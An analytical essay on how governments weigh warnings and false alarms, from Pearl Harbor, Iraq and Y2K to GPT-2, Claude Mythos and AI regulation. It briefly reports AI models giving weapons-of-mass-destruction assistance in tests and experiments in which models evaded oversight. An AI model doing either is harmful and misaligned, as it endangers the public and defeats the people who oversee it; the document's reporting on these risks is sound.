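The false alarm over Iraq came soon after officials had been slow to worry about al-Qaeda. Peter Bergen, an analyst at the research organisation New America, explains in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy, why they then became preoccupied with weapons of mass destruction. The anthrax letters arrived weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The CIA then learned that bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who had shown him a sketch of how to build a bomb. Iraq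 had hidden a weapons programme in the 1980s, and defectors falsely reported that it had one again.

After the ignored warnings of August 2001, anyone would have found it hard to dismiss the warnings about Iraq. But resolving not to ignore the next warning did not help officials judge whether the defectors were telling the truth. The Iraq War also helped bring about what its planners had feared, when some of Saddam Hussein's former officials joined al-Qaeda members in Iraq and the resulting group made chemical weapons.

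The weapons were poor. The group's chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007 killed people with the blast, but not with the gas. The Islamic State, which grew out of the group, had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet it produced only weak mustard gas. Would-be terrorists in Britain, Germany and India tried to make ricin, a poison found in castor beans, but none managed to use it. Bergen contrasts this record with a simpler attack in 2016, when a man with semi-automatic weapons and no terrorist training killed 49 people in a Florida nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters had killed.

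Prevention explains part of this. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the chlorine bombers, told Bergen that his colleagues had put a lot of effort into securing the chlorine and hunting the bomb-makers, but that the attacks were also going badly for the bombers in the meantime.

Bergen thinks AI may change this because terrorists failed at tasks that AI could make easier. Many of them could make good use of technical help. He and a colleague studied 79 terrorists responsible for five major attacks and found that more than half had been to university, and that most of those who took degrees had studied science or technology. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses could not cause disease, but the work showed that AI can design a virus from scratch. In July, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism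 reported that it had asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack.

Decades of failed predictions are a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk of biological terrorism, but that estimate should rise if there is evidence that a barrier has fallen. It is less clear how far it should rise, since Bergen acknowledges that making new viruses is still very complex and requires special laboratories.

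His most recent evidence of how terrorists use AI fits the old pattern. A researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, and learned that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for weapons of mass destruction.

### Counting the false alarms

False alarms are as easy to collect as ignored warnings. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* lists only alarms that its compilers considered baseless, so its selection effect is the reverse of the one in a list of ignored warnings.

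Hansen and Tickner checked lists like this one. In a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, they examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger didn't exist. They sorted the 88 cases as follows:

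| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

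The count is correct, but the strict criteria make false alarms look rarer than they are. The 11 alarms without regulation include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Health agencies never restricted the vaccine, so the case does not count, although the claim was false and frightened many parents into refusing it. The 32 unsettled cases may contain more false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier article on the same 88 cases for labelling highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He has a point, since the 28 "real" risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe.

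The review is more useful for checking the critics' claims. They had chosen these cases as examples of overreaction, yet the list included acid rain and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. When the agency prepared an earlier volume on ignored warnings, its editors also invited industry representatives to send examples of needless precaution, and received no suitable ones. A sceptic who says that experts have raised false alarms before should therefore have to show that those alarms were false.

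Measuring how reliable warnings are requires a list of cases that wasn't compiled to prove a point, preferably one drawn up before anyone knew how the cases would end. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a study by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University that came close to this. Mazur took 31 public controversies about the dangers of technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had collected in the 1970s, and used later science to judge the warnings. He found that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

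A success rate of 58% is far above the 4.6% in the invented example. But Mazur's cases had all become public controversies, and many suspicions that experts quickly rule out never become controversies. Most of his cases also concerned products already in use, whose effects scientists could study. The rate for warnings about systems that don't exist yet could be quite different.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from officials or campaigners. They were also true more often if they didn't appear during a run of other health scares. Heavy publicity made no difference. These are only rough guides, drawn from 31 cases. The biologist Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer, not a research scientist, and in a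 period full of other alarms, but she was right about the harm to wildlife.

By these standards, the warnings about AI are mixed. Some come from published experiments at universities and research institutes, others from campaigners and company heads, and all of them come at a time when people are anxious about AI for many reasons. The finding about publicity is the most useful here because it suggests that hype is not a good reason to dismiss a warning. Someone could improve on Mazur's work by recording warnings about AI as people make them, including the harm and date each one predicts, and checking them years later.

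Hansen and Tickner think the effects of false alarms tend to be short-lived, because governments can quickly correct unnecessary rules. Mazur includes regulators' loss of credibility among the harms. The war in Iraq, which neither study covers, was expensive and slow to correct.

### Disasters that people prevented

The Year 2000 computer bug is the usual example of the prevention paradox, in which a successful warning comes to look like a false alarm. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have taken 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent at least $300 billion finding and fixing the fault. When very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided the danger had been a myth.

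The Y2K bug was real. Programmers found it in a great deal of important software, and a few of the errors they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave about 150 of them incorrect results from a Down's syndrome test.

It is less certain how much disaster the repairs prevented. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. They may have depended less on old computers, and they benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Most likely, the repairs prevented a lot of expensive trouble and some of the money was wasted.

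The evidence about the ozone layer is much clearer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that led to the end of nearly all CFC production. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world without such controls, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

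Even so, the ozone layer is one of the 88 alleged false alarms, because a 1994 book had dismissed the danger. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* helps explain how this can happen. The costs of prevention are usually easy to see, soon due, and borne by people who know they are paying, while the harms of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and further off. After the treaty, refrigerator makers could say what the new gases had cost them, but nobody could name the people who would otherwise have got skin cancer.

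The paradox is also a convenient excuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. The claim can sometimes be checked, because people who prevent a disaster usually leave some trace, such as a fault they repaired or an early measurement of the harm. Programmers repaired thousands of programs affected by the Year 2000 bug, and scientists had measured the loss of ozone before the treaty. Another check is to look at places where nobody took precautions. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976, including countries that had vaccinated nobody, so the American campaign can't have stopped it.

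### GPT-2, seven years later

AI developers have raised alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI researchers including Dario Amodei warned that people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money). The researchers called the decision to withhold it an experiment and said they were not sure it was right.

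According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), many academic language researchers thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the following months, then the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the version half its size.

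Holding back the full GPT-2 model for nine months didn't prevent a disaster, since the harms still didn't follow once the model was released. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that the staged release wasn't much use because other people could easily build a similar model, though it might set a precedent.

OpenAI's forecast about later models has held up better than the alarm about GPT-2. In 2019 it expected the problems of large models to "grow, rather than diminish". In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI, and victims lost nearly $893 million to fraud involving AI, including AI-written phishing emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Those losses were only about 5% of the total of more than $17 billion.

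Political disinformation took longer to have much effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel* covers five influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2024. None got past the second level on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. In October 2026 OpenAI reported a Russian campaign that reached the fifth level, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

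The details differ somewhat from what people feared in 2019. In one part of the campaign, Russian operatives posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Polish news report about one school then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. But WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and that faking material with AI was a minor part of their work. OpenAI also found that stories placed in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did, so the older methods of deception seem to have mattered more than the AI-written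 text.

Sceptics often cite GPT-2 when a company raises a new alarm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Two months later the company released a Mythos-class model to everyone, with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accused Anthropic of playing the media "like a fiddle" and compared the episode to GPT-2 in 2019.

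Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy argue in a 2023 survey that the past is a weak basis for dismissing the risks of AI. They are right that one weak model's failure to do harm is little evidence of what a much stronger one will do. But the same objection applies to people who use the past to raise the alarm, whether they cite 2001 or Challenger.

According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had deemed a model too dangerous for the public in the seven years between GPT-2 and Mythos. A warning this rare is some evidence of danger, which it would not be if companies issued one with every new model.

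Anthropic also had far more evidence than OpenAI did in 2019. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In one test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave early access to technology companies, a bank and other organisations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. Independent experts disagreed about the most alarming claims. The software developer Simon Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was probably justified this time.

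If criminals never do much damage with models like Mythos, many people will probably remember it as another GPT-2. They should then look at the flaws Mythos found. One had existed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

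## How officials decide whether to act on an unlikely but severe warning

Officials have to decide what to do about a warning when it arrives, without the benefit of hindsight. Somebody has to collect the evidence, believe it and judge how the danger compares with others. Somebody then has to persuade a person with the power to act, and other people have to carry out that person's orders. Any of these stages can fail, and a reform that fixes one may not help with the others.

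### Collecting the evidence and believing it

In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. That September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. Today this looks like preparation for an air raid, but Japan was also asking about ships in other ports, and officers in Washington thought Tokyo was just being thorough. They kept the broken code so secret that the commanders in Hawaii never saw the message.

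The commanders did receive a general warning of war on 27 November. General Walter Short thought the main danger was sabotage by local residents, so he ordered his men to park their aircraft close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. On the morning of 7 December, radar operators reported a large formation approaching the island. The lieutenant on duty was expecting American bombers from California and told the operators not to worry.

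Wohlstetter writes in *Pearl Harbor* that several agencies held parts of the relevant intelligence. Some parts got lost among signals that Japan would advance south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy kept others from the people who needed them. In the book's foreword, reprinted by SKMurphy, Thomas Schelling called the result "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a remarkably well-informed government.

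Officials can also miss public evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model called R1, which shocked American policymakers who had assumed that China couldn't compete at that level. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) points out that most AI researchers were not shocked, because Chinese papers and patents had shown the progress as it happened. It attributes the policymakers' surprise partly to how seldom officials talked to researchers.

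The political scientist Richard Betts, quoted in E-International Relations, thinks the people who collect information seldom make the most crucial errors, and the decision-makers who receive it make them most often. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) cites the attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel in October 1973. Officers disregarded signs of it because they contradicted an official assessment that war was unlikely.

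Preconceptions like this one survive because they are usually right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war to him, and he told them they were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice", he is supposed to have said. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time, and his two errors were the world wars. An official whose superiors count only how often he is right has good reason to dismiss such warnings too.

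One common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Langan Riekhof and Lin want policymakers to have one who makes them prepare for seemingly improbable events. Betts doubted the value of devil's advocates, because colleagues may discount an objection if they know someone had to make it, or take a silly one seriously for the same reason. Israel gave a unit in its military intelligence this job after 1973, and Hamas still took the country by surprise in October 2023. But that is only one failure, and nobody can count how many others the unit may have prevented.

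Betts concluded that reforms can make intelligence failures rarer but can't eliminate them. In his later book, he asks policymakers to set priorities and accept that disasters will occasionally happen, according to the CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*. This is sensible advice about surprise attacks, which countries have generally survived and learned from. It helps much less with loss of control over AI, which people who warn about it fear might leave no survivors to learn from it.

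### Ranking one danger against another

There is a simple rule for deciding whether a precaution is worth taking:

probability × share of the loss prevented × loss > cost

In the invented example of 10,000 suspected dangers, a warning had a 4.6% chance of being right. Suppose the disaster would cause a loss of 100 units, of any kind, and a precaution would prevent half of it. The precaution is then worth 0.046 × 0.5 × 100, or about 2.3 units. An official should take it if the precaution itself would cause a loss of 1 unit and refuse it if that loss would be 5.

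Dividing the cost by the loss that the precaution would prevent gives the lowest probability at which it is worth taking:

| Cost of the precaution | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 25 | 50% |

An official doesn't have to think a disaster is likely before spending money to prevent it, and people don't have to agree on the probability. Someone who says 3% and someone who says 70% should both support a precaution that costs 1% of the damage it would prevent. Their disagreement matters only if the precaution costs more than 3% of that damage.

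Officials can also investigate before deciding. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 50, but the danger has only a 4.6% chance of being real, so the precaution isn't worth taking. If an inquiry could establish for certain whether the danger was real, the government would take the precaution only if it was, and would then come out 45 ahead. A 4.6% chance of gaining 45 makes the inquiry worth up to about 2.1. Real inquiries are less reliable, and some would finish too late. Still, a government can often justify investigating a danger before it can justify an expensive attempt to prevent it.

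The rule is much harder to use when experts disagree widely. If one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another puts it at 40%, the ordinary average is about 20%, which depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. Some forecasters prefer a geometric average, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, giving 2%. The precaution that costs 5 is worth taking at 20% but not at 2%, so the decision depends on the averaging method, which few officials would think to ask about.

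People argue less about the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent, though it matters just as much. If the precaution prevented only 1% of the loss instead of half, it would be worth less than 0.05. Someone who is certain that AI threatens humanity could still reasonably oppose a law that would do almost nothing to reduce the threat. A precaution can also do harm, which should be counted against it.

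Extremely large losses cause a different problem. When American agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. For eight billion people, that comes to about $100 quadrillion, so reducing the chance of human extinction by one in a million would be worth $100 billion. But nobody can tell whether a policy has reduced the chance by one in a million, had no effect or slightly increased it. If the loss is infinite, the rule justifies paying any price for any action that might help, and also for the opposite action. For example, slowing AI down might prevent it from killing everyone, but speeding it up might produce a cure for a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone.

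One sensible response is to compare how much each option would change the probability of the catastrophe, without multiplying by the catastrophe's size, and to ask for evidence that the option would change the probability at all. This rules out some actions that would have helped, but it also stops people from winning every argument by describing a bigger catastrophe.

### The one percent doctrine

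In November 2001, after the CIA learned of bin Laden's meeting with a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Vice President Dick Cheney proposed a simple rule. If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, he said, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding how to respond. The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006).

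Cheney was right to be very worried. A nuclear bomb in a city might kill 100,000 people, so a 1% chance of one amounts to 1,000 deaths on average. That risk easily justified sending George Tenet, the director of the CIA, to Pakistan to press its president about the scientists.

But treating 1% as 100% multiplies the value of every precaution by a hundred. In the units used above, a precaution that would prevent half the loss is worth 0.5 at a probability of 1%, but under Cheney's rule the government could spend up to 50 on it. Officials also couldn't rank dangers by probability, because the rule requires the same response to a 1% chance as to a 90% chance. An official with a hundred separate warnings, each with a 1% chance of being right, should expect about one real danger but would have to respond fully to all hundred.

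Betts had described this problem in 1978. According to E-International Relations, he thought that assuming the worst was expensive, and that officials who treated every threat as serious would become less sensitive to the real ones. Suskind argued that the same way of thinking helped lead the United States into the Iraq War. Under the ordinary rule, officials would have had to estimate how likely Saddam Hussein was to have the weapons and give them to terrorists, how much an invasion would reduce that danger, and how many people it might kill. Cheney's rule made the first estimate unnecessary and drew attention away from the others.

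### Persuading someone with the power to act

Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, which concerns a long-term danger, from tactical warning, which concerns a particular attack, target or attacker. Small Wars Journal's *This Week at War* (2012) observes that the United States had strategic warning before both Pearl Harbor and 11 September but lacked tactical warning.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former navy intelligence officer, compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to defeat. He found that the defenders succeeded when they had precise information about the attack and leaders who were willing to listen, rather than more imagination or cleverer analysis. He thinks this difference explains why officials act on some warnings and not others.

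The Battle of Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, is his best military example. American codebreakers had found that Japan was about to attack a place it called AF, which they believed was the Pacific island base of Midway. To convince the doubters, they had the base broadcast a false report that its water plant had broken down. They soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet, and American aircraft sank four of its carriers.

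Dahl's example from terrorism is a 1993 plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels in New York. The plotters were followers of Omar Abdel Rahman, the cleric whose release bin Laden later wanted to secure by hijacking an aircraft. An informer, Emad Salem, recorded them planning the attack, and FBI agents arrested them while they were mixing explosives. The FBI had dropped Salem the year before, partly because he would not wear a recording device, and took him back only after the World Trade Center was bombed that February. Salem had been close to the same circle all along, so the case supports Dahl's point about officials' willingness to listen at least as well as his point about the precision of warnings.

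General warnings tend to be imprecise and receive little attention. In January 2019 the US director of national intelligence warned Congress that a pandemic could cause massive death and disability. But Dahl (2020) notes in *Warnings Unheeded, Again* that the same testimony also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) criticizes pandemic warnings for being full of words like "could" and "possibly", giving no rough date or death rate, and recommending little except taking the danger seriously.

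Dahl is probably right about what it takes to stop a particular attack, but his evidence is less complete than it looks. A plot that police defeat with precise information leaves a detailed record, while there may be no record at all if plotters give up because a vague warning led to tighter security. An Air University Press reviewer of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* adds that even a precise warning can be useless. It isn't clear what the United States could have done to prevent the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, even with good warning.

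Preparation, unlike interception, can begin with a general warning. Nobody needed to know which virus was coming, or when, to decide that the United States should store more masks. Strategic warning gives officials time to move money, make plans and build reserves, and they waste that time if they wait for details first.

Loss of control of AI has no plotters to overhear, so the nearest equivalent to a tactical warning would be a test result showing that a particular model can and does evade its developers' controls. Officials who insist on something more definite may not get it until a system is already out of control. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* criticises the belief, common in the US Defense Department, that intelligence agencies will provide clear and infallible details of when and how a war will begin. People waiting for an unambiguous warning about AI may be making a similar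 mistake.

Officials may reject even a precise warning that comes with a proposed remedy. In January 1994 General Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York about an informer in a Hutu militia. The informer described orders to register all the Tutsi in the capital, which he thought was preparation for exterminating them, and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Dallaire intended to seize the militia's weapons within 36 hours, but his superiors forbade it. Three months earlier, 18 American soldiers had died in a raid in Somalia, and the officials in New York feared another disaster. That April, soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the genocide killed at least 500,000 people. Dallaire had also written in his cable that the informer might be setting a trap, so the warning was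 less conclusive than it now seems.

*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines the conflicts in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. It treats the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion, in which the political situation and the relationship between the warner and the recipient matter as well as the evidence. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, by Meyer and colleagues, explains that a warning may contain claims about what is going to happen, why it matters to the recipient, and what the recipient should do.

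The August 2001 memo to President Bush described what bin Laden wanted to do, and Bush hardly needed an explanation of why that mattered. But the memo proposed no action, because CIA analysts traditionally leave policy to policymakers. The Phoenix memo, also written that summer, contained four recommendations, but nobody with the power to order them saw it. Jen Easterly's proposed AI risks council would provide both a proposal and someone able to act on it.

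Meyer began the research because he doubted the usual story that leaders receive plenty of excellent warnings but don't want to hear them. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) quotes him as saying that the findings challenge accounts that blame officials' unwillingness to listen or act. Langan Riekhof and Lin have nearly the opposite worry, that dwelling on failures of warning lets policymakers avoid blame for their own inaction. They want inquiries to examine why leaders made no plans.

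Each view fits some cases. It would be unfair to blame an official for ignoring a warning that included no advice on what to do, unless he had never asked for any. An official who received a clear claim, a reason to care and a workable proposal owes people an explanation for refusing it. The United Nations officials of 1994 had a bad explanation, although they could not have known how bad. Meyer also hopes better warnings would make it easier to hold people to account.

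### Why officials who are convinced may still wait

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said in July 2025 that the Defense Department was well aware of AI and didn't need a wake-up call. "What they need to do is to get out of bed", he said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He wanted the department to find and repair flaws in its software before enemies could use AI to exploit them. He thought some officials were excusing their delay by saying that a far more powerful AI would soon change everything.

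Elected leaders have another reason to wait. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparation, even though the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage. A president who spends $10 million on flood defences may therefore gain no votes for preventing $150 million of damage, much of which would have occurred after the president left office.

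Later research complicates this account. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate how much the public wants preparation. Both findings may be true, because people can favour flood defences when a researcher asks and still not notice whether their government has built any. In that case, a politician who prepared visibly might win some votes. This would be harder with AI, where preparation consists largely of tests and software repairs that few voters will see.

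False alarms also make officials cautious about acting on later warnings, as happened in Israel in 1973. In May, General David Elazar, the chief of staff, thought an Egyptian attack was likely and put the army on alert, but no attack came. He was worried again in October, but according to Betts's source, he had lost so much credibility that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers who thought war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, before Israel had finished calling up its reserves.

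The best-known evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths comes from tornadoes. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that more people died when a tornado struck an area where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A typical difference in that share between areas (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the economists could not fully allow for, but people's own accounts are consistent with the explanation that false alarms make them take warnings less seriously. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service found that many residents had become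 complacent because they heard the sirens so often.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are surer, but they will then miss more storms. Whether this saves lives depends on how people respond. Suppose forecasters warn of eight tornadoes in ten and half the people warned take shelter. The warnings then protect 40% of the people in danger. If forecasters warn of only seven in ten, but two-thirds of the people warned take shelter because they trust the warnings more, the warnings protect about 47%.

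Warning fatigue can have causes other than false alarms. Location data from 17 million phones in Ukraine show that people moved quickly to shelter when an app warned them of an attack, but less so as the war went on. The accuracy of the alerts doesn't explain the change, and people responded least after living under a state of emergency for a long time. People may similarly tire of warnings about AI before anyone has shown the warnings to be wrong.

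PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends that forecasters state their uncertainty in every warning and explain publicly why an alarm turned out to be false. This should help, because someone told there is a one-in-five chance of a tornado has no reason to feel deceived if none comes. Someone told that AI will certainly cause a catastrophe soon does have reason to feel deceived if it doesn't happen.

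### Choosing whom to listen to

Richard Clarke, who warned about al-Qaeda in 2001, and R.P. Eddy, a former White House colleague, published *Warnings* in 2017. In it, they try to work out how officials could recognise the next person whose warning deserves attention. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

Clarke and Eddy studied people who had given accurate warnings before disasters and drew up a list of signs in four groups:

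- The warning is about something that has never happened before, or that seems too outlandish or too large to take in.
- The person giving it is a proven expert who works from data, questions accepted views, and feels anxious and personally responsible. He or she may also be abrasive.
- The officials who receive it are busy with other matters, don't understand the subject, or think it is somebody else's job.
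- The critics demand more certainty than the evidence can give, or have careers and reputations invested in the accepted view.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, told American regulators for years that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. In 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a Japanese geologist, urged officials reviewing the safety of the Fukushima nuclear plant to take account of a huge tsunami in the year 869.

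A selection effect weakens Clarke and Eddy's approach, because they started with warnings they knew to be right and had no similar group of mistaken ones for comparison. Suppose 80% of accurate warners rely on data, but so do 60% of mistaken ones. Learning that a warner relies on data would then raise the chance that the danger is real from 4.6% to only about 6%.

Some of the signs fit people whose warnings were wrong. Paul Ehrlich was a deeply anxious scientist with plenty of figures, and he predicted famines so terrible that they were hard to imagine, but they did not come. The bank analyst Meredith Whitney, another of Clarke and Eddy's cases, is a better test because she gave two famous warnings. In October 2007 she said that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend, and she was right. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American local governments, worth hundreds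 of billions of dollars, and nothing close to that happened the following year. She had the same expertise and willingness to defy the consensus both times. Clarke was right about al-Qaeda, but around the same time he was also warning of a "digital Pearl Harbor".

When busy officials or critics with reputations to protect dismiss a new warning, that is little help in judging it, because they will dismiss a crank just as readily as someone who is right.

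Expertise and data are the most useful items on the list, provided that officials check the data and don't rely only on the expert's reputation. Markopolos, for example, pointed out that Madoff claimed to be trading more options than existed on the whole exchange, which regulators could have confirmed with a few telephone calls.

The second half of the book is a fairer test of Clarke and Eddy's method, because they applied it to seven warnings whose outcomes they didn't know. The warnings were about AI, pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, attacks on machines connected to the internet, gene editing and asteroids. A pandemic came within three years, but so many people had predicted one that this is only modest evidence for the method. No asteroid or nuclear winter has followed, but nobody had predicted either by 2026. Seven warnings, most of them undated, are too few to show whether the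 method works.

For AI, Clarke and Eddy chose Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who argues that an AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. In 2017 he fitted many of their signs, since he was anxious, unorthodox and describing something that had never happened, but he was a weaker match on data because his case rested almost entirely on theory. Researchers have since tested AI models for some of the behaviour he worried about, such as evading oversight, and have sometimes found it. An official in 2026 can examine those experiments directly, whatever their opinion of Yudkowsky.

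## What governments have done in response to warnings about AI

Since 2023 governments have repeated the warnings about AI, started testing AI models and persuaded companies to make several rounds of promises. People who compare AI with the summer of 2001 often say that governments are ignoring the warnings, which is therefore not quite true. But governments have made far fewer binding rules, and President Trump has called the gravest warnings a hoax while signing an agreement about some of the same dangers.

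### Statements, monitoring, promises and rules

Government responses differ mainly in how much they oblige anyone to do.

- Statements oblige nobody to do anything. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in England, acknowledging that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm.
- Monitoring means that officials examine models themselves or collect reports of incidents. Britain founded an institute to test advanced models in the same month. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
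- Companies make voluntary commitments, which a government can announce but can't enforce. Seven companies promised President Biden in July 2023 that outside experts would test their models before release. Eight more joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.
- Binding rules carry penalties. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. California passed a law called SB 53 the following month, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes as the first in the United States to regulate developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

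The US government dropped a binding rule on AI safety testing and later introduced a voluntary one. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump cancelled it when he returned to office and did not introduce his own rules until June 2026, according to Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026). Under his order, federal officials can examine advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. He had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days to examine models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

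The administration has also kept the details of this review confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump in September to publish them. Until he does, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials have ever asked a company to hold back a model.

Yet in June, soon after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, the same administration made the company suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and to the more powerful Mythos. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, as Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* recounts. The ban was brief, but it shows that officials who oppose regulation can still stop a model when they see a threat to national security.

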